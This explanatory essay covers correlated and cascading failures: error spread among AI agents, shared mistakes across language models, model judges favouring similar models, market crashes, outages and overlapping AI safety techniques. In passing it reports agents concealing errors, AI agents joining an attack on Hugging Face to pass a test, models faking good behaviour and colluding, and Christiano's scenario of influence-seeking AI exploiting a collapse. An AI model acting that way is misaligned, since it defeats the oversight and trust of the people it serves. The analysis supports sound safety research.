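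Giving an agent bad instructions lowered performance more with GPT-4o (18.2 per cent) than with GPT-3.5 (11.4 per cent), probably because GPT-4o was better at hiding its errors, as instructed. In a few cases corrupted messages raised performance, by as much as 12.1 per cent in one debate system, possibly because an obvious mistake prompted the other agents to check more carefully.

### The condition for an error to spread

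*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of a mistake in the way epidemiologists model a disease. An agent can adopt an error from another agent it exchanges messages with, at a rate β (unrelated to the β for shared causes), and can correct its own error at a rate δ. The pattern of connections contributes a number ρ. An error grows at first if

βρ > δ

The ratio βρ/δ plays the part of λ, the branching ratio.

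If ten agents all exchange messages with one another, an error can pass directly from one agent to nine others, so ρ is 9. If nine of them exchange messages only with the tenth, a coordinator, an error can pass from each of the nine only to the coordinator, and from the coordinator to all nine. The average growth per step is √(1 × 9), so ρ is 3.

Suppose that in each round an agent has a 5 per cent chance of adopting an error from any one contact that holds it, and a 20 per cent chance of correcting an error of its own. With all the agents connected to each other, λ = 0.05 × 9/0.2 = 2.25, and the error spreads. The same chances give λ = 0.75 in the group with a coordinator, so the error dies out there.

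The model closely matched the observed spread in groups arranged as a star, a chain and a mesh. But the researchers chose its parameters to fit those observations, which is easier than predicting a result in advance. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) attempted such a prediction in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They measured how individual agents responded to errors in the material they received, then used those measurements to predict how strongly errors would affect the final answer. They tested six ways of organising agents on ten sets of questions, using three versions of the Qwen model.

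The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84, where 1 would mean the predictions ranked every case correctly. A simpler statistical method reached 0.47. The higher correlation suggests engineers could find a group's weak points by testing its agents one at a time, at least when the group resembles those in the study.

Comparing errors to a disease has limits, because contact with a mistaken agent does not always make things worse. An agent that spots another agent's mistake may check its own work more carefully. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets the effect of an exchange depend on whether the sender is right or wrong, and allows that effect to be beneficial. Information about these exchanges generally improved predictions of which agents would err, though the size of the improvement varied with the task and the arrangement of the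 agents.

Agents can also give up a correct answer under pressure. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reviews earlier work in which agents conformed to a mistaken peer, and notes that debate does not consistently beat a simple vote. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, claims that larger models agree almost completely and hardly ever correct one another, because they give more persuasive reasons. If that holds generally, better models would make fewer initial errors but would also be less likely to correct them. The 22.7 per cent reduction in factual errors that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured suggests that checking still worked for at least some of the larger models of 2025.

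### A group that ignores a dead member

In a larger experiment, reported in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), a failed agent had almost no effect on the group's performance. Up to 128 agents searched for information and posted their findings in a shared store. Nobody assigned jobs, and no agent had to wait for another. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step to seven working ones, the group scored 19.4 per cent, the same as the seven scored alone.

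In Perrow's terms the agents are loosely coupled, and the result is good evidence that loose coupling protects a group when one agent stops working. The failed agent posted nothing, so the result does not show whether loose coupling also protects against an agent that posts convincing falsehoods. An entry like the empty contact list in the Gradient Institute's example might still mislead the whole group.

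### How often two models give the same wrong answer

The standard remedy for an unreliable part is to check it against a different one. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) likewise propose that independent mechanisms cross-check AI agents' conclusions. Whether this works depends on how independent the mechanisms are. An experiment in 1986 tested such independence in programs written by separate teams of people.

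*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. The study used more than 350 models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores. For each pair of models, it counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

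| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected from random choice | 33.3% | 12.7% |

The expected rates differ because a Helm question has three wrong answers, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

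Using models from different developers reduced agreement on errors only a little. With other factors held constant, two Helm models from the same developer agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different developers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was 6.6 points, and sharing an underlying design added another 7.6 points.

On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 points higher, six times the effect of a shared developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same improvement added about 5 points. On both leaderboards, the most accurate models, which a careful buyer would want, were the most likely to share their remaining mistakes.

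Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than if they guessed at random. If the answer key were wrong, accurate models would all choose the correct answer, and the benchmark would count them as making the same error. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Comparing the models with people who took the same test would be more informative.

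The researchers also had 20 models rate job applicants from their CVs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the best-rated quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a different model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were probably poor candidates for any employer, but a good candidate whom one model underrates would have trouble with the others too.

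### What a majority vote gains

Suppose that three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent. If all three err on the same questions, the rate stays at 10 per cent, and the second and third models only add cost.

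Real models presumably fall between these cases. The next table also shows a case in which half of each model's errors come from a cause that makes all the models err at once, as in the beta-factor model, and the rest are independent.

| Errors with a shared cause | 3 models | 5 models | 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

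When half the errors are shared, going from three models to nine barely helps, because the shared 5 per cent remains. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, and argues that designers have to change things such as how far agents share failures, rather than just add agents.

The 60 per cent from Helm measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. It does not measure how often they err on the same question, so it is not the share of errors with a common cause that this table uses. If three models err independently on 10 per cent of four-option questions, a wrong answer wins the majority about 1.0 per cent of the time when they pick wrong answers at random, and about 1.7 per cent of the time when any two that err agree in 60 per cent of cases. Both figures are lower than 2.8 per cent because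 two mistaken models may now choose different wrong answers. The three answers then all differ, and the system can refer the question to a person.

The greater danger is that the same questions are hard for every model. A company can check this by giving its models tasks with known answers. If two models each fail 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both should fail on 1 per cent of tasks. If the figure is much higher, the second model is a poor check on the first.

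### Models that judge similar models

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work because people cannot read all of it. Shared errors weaken this check. If both models make the same error, the one doing the checking will mark the wrong answer as correct.

In a made-up example, a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 70 right. The judge, which would get 80 right, accepts only answers that match its own. It is wrong on 5 of the questions the model got right and 15 of the 30 the model got wrong, so it accepts 65 correct answers. If the two pick their wrong answers independently and at random, the judge also accepts 5 wrong answers, giving the model a score of 70, which happens to be accurate. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the 15 questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers and the score rises to 74.

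Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern among real models on Helm. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot credit a correct answer that it mistakes for a wrong one.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. They found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves and, as Kim, Garg and colleagues also found, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Because the two teams used different measures, this second result is less likely to be an artefact of either one.

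A model from another developer is therefore a better judge than one from the same developer, but probably not by as much as a buyer would hope. Some work can be checked without relying on any model's judgment, for example by running a program against a test or looking up a record in a database. Such checks miss whatever the person or model that wrote the test forgot, but they do not share the errors of the model being checked unless a similar model wrote the test.

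### From test questions to working systems

None of these experiments involved a power plant or a live cloud service. The tasks were short, and agents could usually reconsider before anyone acted on their answers. At PocketOS the database was gone within seconds, so a second agent reviewing the work afterwards could not have prevented the loss. However, mistakes in a working system are often easier to notice than wrong answers to test questions, for example when a website stops loading.

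The models also differ from those companies now use. GPT-3.5 was already old when Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested it, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-5. They should make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the trend with accuracy suggests that their remaining mistakes could be more alike. That trend comes from comparing models at one point in time, however, and developers may have changed their training methods since.

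Keeping these measurements up to date would take fairly little work. Leaderboards already collect every model's answers to the same questions, and Kim, Garg and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to publish how often models err together. A company could study how errors spread in its own system by making a copy that cannot affect customers, planting a false figure in one agent's message, and tracing which agents repeat it. For that kind of error, λ is the average number of agents that take the figure directly from one agent.

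## What the cases share, where they differ, and which safeguards stopped the spread

Experimenters can run a group of AI agents with and without a planted error, but nobody can rerun a blackout, so the nearest substitute is to compare well-documented failures. The table compares eight of them with the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which involved no central controller. Most times in the table are approximate.

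| Incident | Trigger | What carried it onward | Time to full extent | Did automation hinder recovery? | What ended it | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Brief reset of one switch | Calls from recovering switches | Unclear | Yes, restarted switches crashed others | Less signalling traffic | 9 hours |
| US stock market, 2010 | Large automated sale | Programs selling to one another | 13 minutes | Partly, many programs stopped buying | Five-second pause, then new buyers | 15 minutes |
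| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty data file | Automatic updates | 78 minutes | Yes, computers reloaded the file on restarting | Withdrawal of the file, repair by hand | 10 days |
| Iberian grid, 2025 | High voltage | Disconnections that raised the voltage further | 90 seconds | Partly, solar plants restarted on their own | Separation from France and Morocco | 16 hours |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Late use of an old plan | Expired leases, backlogs, misleading health checks | 7 hours, in stages | Yes, at every stage | Engineers restricting automation | 14.5 hours |
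| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Change to database permissions | Automatic distribution of a faulty file | Minutes for each file | Yes, new bad files replaced good ones | Return to an old file | 3 hours |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Dark traffic signals | A shared queue for human help | 5 hours | Probably, recalled cars met more dark signals | Suspension and gradual recall | Next day |
| Virginia data centres, July 2026 | Fault on a power line | Voltage rise after the first sites disconnected | Unclear | Unclear | The second wave caused no third | 9 minutes, for the grid |
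| AI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | One agent's discovery of a weakness | Messages on a shared board | Hours | No sign of it | Many agents stopped, then Hugging Face cut access | 2 days |

Failures usually spread much faster than anyone could repair them. Spain's grid took about 600 times as long to recover as it did to collapse, and CrowdStrike's customers took almost 200 times as long to recover as the faulty file took to reach them. The stock market and the Virginia grid recovered within minutes because most of their parts still worked and could respond without a technician visiting each one.

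These are famous failures, so they say little about how often safeguards work.

### Failures that spread and failures that were already there

AT&T's failure and the Iberian blackout were mainly cascades, while CrowdStrike's was a common-cause failure, so the remedies differed. AT&T's engineers reduced the traffic between machines, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file. A staged rollout would have caught CrowdStrike's file early, but it could not have stopped a voltage rise already under way across Spain.

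Most of the cascades also required a weakness that several systems shared. AT&T's switches had the same flaw, and Virginia's data centres followed similar rules for switching to backup power. Removing a shared weakness lowers the branching ratio, λ, and can stop a cascade without removing any of the connections.

### Faults in recovery and protection

Seven of the nine incidents involved equipment or rules meant for protection or recovery. At Amazon, for example, a clean-up routine deleted the plan in use, and later a failover system removed healthy machines. The exceptions are the stock market, where the trouble started with an ordinary sale, and the AI agents.

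Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Protective equipment acts in emergencies, so it will appear in accident reports whether it helped or harmed. But there are also reasons to expect more faults in it. Recovery programs seldom run, so their mistakes stay hidden longer than mistakes in everyday work. A shared disturbance often sets off many of them at once, in a combination nobody has tried. Unlike most ordinary programs, they also have the authority to stop things.

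Limiting how much capacity automation can remove, as Amazon committed to doing, is more promising than removing automatic protection, because the relays that deepened Spain's blackout may also have prevented damage to its transformers.

### Machines that kept working without their controller

Amazon's virtual machines kept running while the software managing them was stuck, and Amazon's database stayed reachable with the DNS automation switched off. Waymo's cars, by contrast, stopped when nobody answered their requests.

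Keeping the last good settings works when they stay valid for longer than the controller is likely to be down. An address record may be valid for days, but permission to cross an intersection is valid for only seconds, so a car needs a safe action it can take without the controller. Keeping old settings is even harder in power grids, because supply and demand change continually and a plant that froze its output would soon produce the wrong amount.

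Working independently can also create problems for others. When Virginia's data centres moved to backup power, for example, they raised the voltage for everyone still on the grid.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

In every case so far except the AI agents', a company or grid operator had some authority over the machines involved. A stock market has no such operator. Competing firms run trading programs that react to the same prices and to one another's orders.

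On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4 per cent fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Staff at the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program that was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

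High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began to sell too, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The fund's program counted all this trading as volume, so it sold faster.

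In a simple model, each contract the program sells changes hands m times within a minute before it reaches someone who keeps it. Those trades lead the program to sell 0.09m more contracts in the next minute, so λ = 0.09m. At m = 5, λ is 0.45 and the extra selling dies out. If m exceeds about 11, λ exceeds 1 and the extra selling grows until the order runs out. The true value of m is unknown, but the program could not distinguish trades with new buyers from repeated trades of the same contracts.

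At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on stopping it. The pause interrupted the trading between programs and gave other buyers time to place orders.

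The pause may be only part of the reason prices stopped falling, since low prices would probably have attracted buyers eventually. Individual shares, a partial comparison, had no such pause, and some kept falling for several more minutes.

Many trading firms had their own safeguards, which stopped their programs when prices moved sharply so that staff could check for errors. As firms withdrew one by one, some shares ran out of serious buyers, and orders to sell were matched with placeholder bids as low as a cent, which nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Pausing trading for everyone had let buyers gather, but the firms' separate pauses removed them from the market, much as separate relays disconnected plants that Spain's grid needed.

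The exchange's owner criticised the regulators' emphasis on the fund, saying that its order made up little more than 1 per cent of the day's E-Mini trading. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large deceptive orders that day, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel). These points matter more to the question of who started the fall or made the market fragile than to how selling spread between programs.

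### What later trading halts did

American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close. They stop it again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

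The exchanges were evaluating their own rules, and the figures are less clear than their conclusion. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, by as much as 5 percentage points. These lower closes don't show that the halts failed, because a halt may interrupt selling that triggers more selling but cannot change the bad news itself.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a more independent academic study, concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and buyers returned, especially to the shares that had fallen most.

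Halts caused more trouble on 24 August 2015. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, partly because staff handle some of the opening by hand on volatile days. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares, opened anyway. With no current price for many of the shares they held, some funds fell steeply. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts in individual securities, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. That is more than three halts per product on average, so one pause was evidently not enough for many of them.

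The delayed openings also kept the market-wide trading halt from triggering. According to the SEC staff's findings, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the official S&P 500 used the previous trading day's prices for shares that had not yet opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent. The largest fund tracking it fell 7.8 per cent. It is uncertain whether a halt would have helped, since the fund had already recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

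A trading halt, like a relay, depends on a measurement. The 2021 working group recommended that a separate organisation calculate the S&P 500 independently, so that the market-wide safeguard would no longer depend on a single calculation.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

A second calculation helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. For software, the classic test of this is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It examined N-version programming, in which several programmers or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

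Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

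Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if each version had failed independently at its own rate. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some mistakes came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs from the two universities shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several.

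The published counts also allow an estimate of how much voting would have helped. The table averages over all possible groups of three versions and counts the vote as wrong when at least two of the three fail.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | 702 |
| Majority of three, as observed | 37 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1 |

Three versions were about 19 times as reliable as one, on average, but someone who assumed that the versions failed independently would have expected them to be more than 600 times as reliable. In a system where lives are at stake, this overestimate could be more dangerous than the remaining faults, because engineers may test less as a result. Some advocates of the method had suggested that each version could be less reliable, since the vote would make up for it.

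Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, with versions of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they wrote that the result did not mean N-version programming never works. Critics questioned how well the students' programs represented the method at its best. Others later used the same data to defend the method, arguing that several imperfect versions usually beat one. That is true of these 27 programs on average, but better programs might gain less from voting. If careful testing removes the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leaves those that everyone makes, voting can correct few of the remaining errors.

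*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic". Cost had kept N-version programming mostly in safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again. Making the versions independent may now be harder than producing them, because versions written by one model can share its tendencies, and even models from different developers often make the same errors.

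A more modest way to use two versions is to stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results, and an Airbus system for the wings' movable surfaces that disconnected itself if its versions disagreed. This method catches any mistake that only one version makes, without deciding which version is right. It does not catch shared mistakes, and it suits only systems that have a safe way to stop.

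In the AT&T case, diversity helped because customers could switch to rival networks that ran different software. But diversity can also cause faults. L3Harris blamed the November 2026 air traffic outage on an incompatibility between two types of router, though the maker of one of them disagreed.

### Whether layers of AI safety share their weak points

AI developers increasingly combine several imperfect safety techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the possible benefit. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. If a tenth of each technique's failures have a cause that defeats all ten, the probability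 that all ten fail is about one in a hundred.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
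- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique. The table follows the reasoning in their text.

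| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to be well behaved | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
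| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on one narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

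Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training can all fail under the same five conditions. These techniques are also among the easiest to add to current methods, so a developer who combined them for convenience would get less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition could defeat both. No one has tested whether they work well together, or built debate into a leading model.

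Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is theoretical. It records whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely that is, and two techniques exposed to the same condition need not both fail when it occurs. It also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and other measures outside training. Those may be more independent, although neither training nor the isolation of their test environment stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Such a table is mainly useful for choosing which safeguard to add next, because a mediocre technique with different weaknesses can add more protection than a good one that fails when the existing ones do.

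### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow thought that layers of protection could not solve the problem in systems that are both tightly coupled and full of unexpected interactions, because each layer adds parts that can interact. He also thought that these systems need two kinds of control that an organisation cannot fully combine. Control must be central because tight coupling lets trouble spread too fast for consultation, but it must also be local because only people close to the equipment can understand the unexpected interactions.

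Researchers of high-reliability organisations argue that some organisations can run hazardous, interdependent technologies with few accidents. *Machine Failing*, an article on military software, summarises their case, citing the excellent safety records of the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. The researchers credit a habit of learning from failures, respect for expertise regardless of rank, and a structure that can move authority to the centre or the front line as needed.

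Amazon's outage is strong evidence for Perrow's theory, because it began with an interaction between several sensible reliability mechanisms. The conflict he described between central and local control also appears among machines. CrowdStrike distributed files centrally, so one mistake reached everyone. Spain's relays each responded to local conditions, regardless of the effect on the grid.

Other cases support his critics. CrowdStrike could have prevented its crash with a check that it added within the following week. Waymo's emergency hotline had failed six months before the blackout, and a router upgrade had disrupted the air traffic network in 2009. An organisation devoted to learning from small failures might have acted on these warnings. But hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because the same organisations surely had many other warnings that led to nothing.

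The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose one system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. Over a century, the first has a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident and the second about 10 per cent. Both will have one eventually, as Perrow held, but good management has still made a large difference. We cannot measure that difference from a collection of accidents, because it omits the systems that ran safely.

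The Navy's example applies less well to fast systems, because a crew can hand a decision to its most experienced member only if there are minutes to spare. Spain's grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, and the decisive pause on the futures market lasted five seconds. In such systems, people have to make most of their judgements beforehand, when they set limits and decide what the machines may do alone.

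*Machine Failing* argues that both theories overlook this earlier stage. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. The accident was foreseeable, so it does not fit Perrow's theory well. Better habits in the battery would not have repaired the program, but closer contact between the crews and the programmers might have. Such contact might also have helped in several cases here, where the people affected had no part in writing the rule the machines followed.

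Some writers accept that accidents will happen and look for benefits in them. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack on Hugging Face to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that copied itself to about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Researchers who happened to know one another organised the defence by telephone and bulletin board. The worm led to the first permanent team for responding to computer emergencies, which started with four part-time staff. Similar teams took well over a decade to spread. Learning from accidents in this way is slow, and it requires that people can still communicate and make repairs afterwards.

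## Could a joint failure become too large to recover from

The researchers who stopped the Morris worm could still telephone one another. In most of the later cases, people also repaired the failed system with tools that still worked. Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that an automated society may eventually lose this ability, so that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

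### Christiano's argument

The essay describes how AI could go badly wrong without a single system suddenly taking over the world. The part about a joint failure has four steps:

1. Companies, police forces, governments and armies hand more and more of their work to machine-learning systems, until society depends on them.
2. A local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, puts a few of these systems in conditions unlike those of their training, and they go wrong.
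3. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems outside the conditions of their training. Frightened people make mistakes as well.
4. People cannot repair the damage unaided, and the machines that would help them are failing too.

Suppose a supermarket chain's ordering program was trained on years of normal sales. A cyberattack stops card payments for a day, and afterwards customers buy a month's food at once. The program treats this as a lasting rise in demand and orders thirty times as much as usual. A haulage company's program then assigns all its lorries to the supermarket's orders because they are the largest, and deliveries to a hospital stop. Each program works as it was trained to, but the others have created conditions that its training didn't cover.

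"Correlated" suggests a common cause, though Christiano mostly describes a cascade. Both can happen together. Systems that learned from the same ordinary years all handle unusual conditions poorly, and each failure makes conditions more unusual for the systems still working.

Christiano leaves the last step, from joint failure to permanent loss, largely implicit. He writes only that it is hard to see how "unaided humans" could withstand such a failure without a large effort to depend less on fragile machines. This step matters because a failure can also spread through a highly automated society and end the same day. In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found the scenario too vague to distinguish a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one, which made him less confident in it. He asked whether AI systems would need control of armies or basic infrastructure.

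### Whether some systems would gain from a collapse

Christiano also claims that some AI systems would seek influence, and his idea of a permanent loss rests mainly on this claim. He thinks such a failure would differ from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

Training keeps the versions of a model that score well. A model that pursued influence could score as well as one that simply did its job, because good results would earn it more users and more responsibility. Developers might release such a model without knowing it. The model would do best by behaving well as long as people could shut it down and manage without it, but once people could no longer recover from a joint failure, it might gain more from the aftermath of one than from continuing to cooperate.

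This claim and the argument about dependence need separate evidence. A faulty update could cause more damage than people could repair, even if no system sought influence. AI systems could also take control without any outage, as in Christiano's example of military leaders whose order nobody carries out. He says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. In the comments, he says he expects people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, though he is far from certain.

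Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and strengthen the safeguards. He compared them to world leaders. Society might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that is unlikely unless they have a strong way to coordinate and hold one another to the plan.

Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that AI systems might expect people to take back their influence eventually, or might be able to seize resources faster in the chaos. He also doubted they would need much coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders took power for themselves without a strong agreement to do so. Dai thought the leaders of rich democracies refrain from coups mainly because they would gain little.

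A simple calculation shows when Ngo's objection is strongest. Suppose people hold a share h of all wealth and power, and AI systems hold the rest. A catastrophe destroys a share d of the total and leaves everything else to the AI systems. Their holding changes from 1 − h to 1 − d, so as a group they gain only if

d < h

If people hold 70 per cent and the catastrophe destroys half of everything, AI systems that take all of what remains go from 30 per cent of the original total to 50. If people hold only 30 per cent, the AI systems fall from 70 to 50. AI systems therefore have less incentive to cause a collapse as they gain influence, although they become more able to cause one. But one system may gain even if the group loses. Dai's point also matters here, because a system that expects to lose its influence anyway has less to protect.

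A commenter, niplav, thought that systems planning to turn on people would be tempted to act before their rivals did, and that this would alert people to the danger. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours without any binding agreement, so coordination may be easier than Ngo assumed. But most were copies of one model, and they were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting influence. Their attack also alerted people, as niplav would have predicted.

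### A model of two networks that need each other

Christiano gives no numbers for his cascade. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known mathematical model of a failure that passes back and forth between two systems.

A hypothetical system has one network of power stations and another of communications centres. Each power station supplies one centre, which in turn controls that station, so if either fails, the other does too. A station or centre also fails if it loses its connection to the main group in its own network. Removing some power stations at random cuts off other stations, and the centres that all these stations supplied fail. Losing those centres cuts off more centres, whose power stations then fail, and so on until no more failures follow.

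Let p be the share of power stations that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per station or centre, and S the share of each network that still works at the end. For one large network on its own, with its links placed at random,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

The part in brackets is the probability that at least one of a station's links leads to the working group. When the two networks depend on each other, a station and its partner both need such a link, which squares that part:

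S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The table gives the solutions for k = 4.

| Power stations removed | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and loses its main group only when 75 per cent of its stations are gone. A pair of networks that depend on each other looks only a little worse at first, but collapses completely at about 39 per cent. An operator who had seen the pair survive 30 per cent damage would have little warning of the collapse.

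Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few stations with very many links, can make joint failures worse. Hubs help a single network survive random damage, but when two networks depend on each other, a hub may fail because its partner in the other network has few links.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every node depends on exactly one randomly chosen partner and stops working as soon as that partner fails, with no battery or spare supplier to keep it running.

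Later work relaxed these assumptions. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in *Interdependent Networks* (2010) that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work alone. If random damage strikes both networks equally and k is 4, the collapse is abrupt only when more than half of the nodes depend on a partner. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski found in *Percolation Transitions Are Not Always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent* (2011) that networks laid out on a map can also shrink gradually if each node depends on a nearby node.

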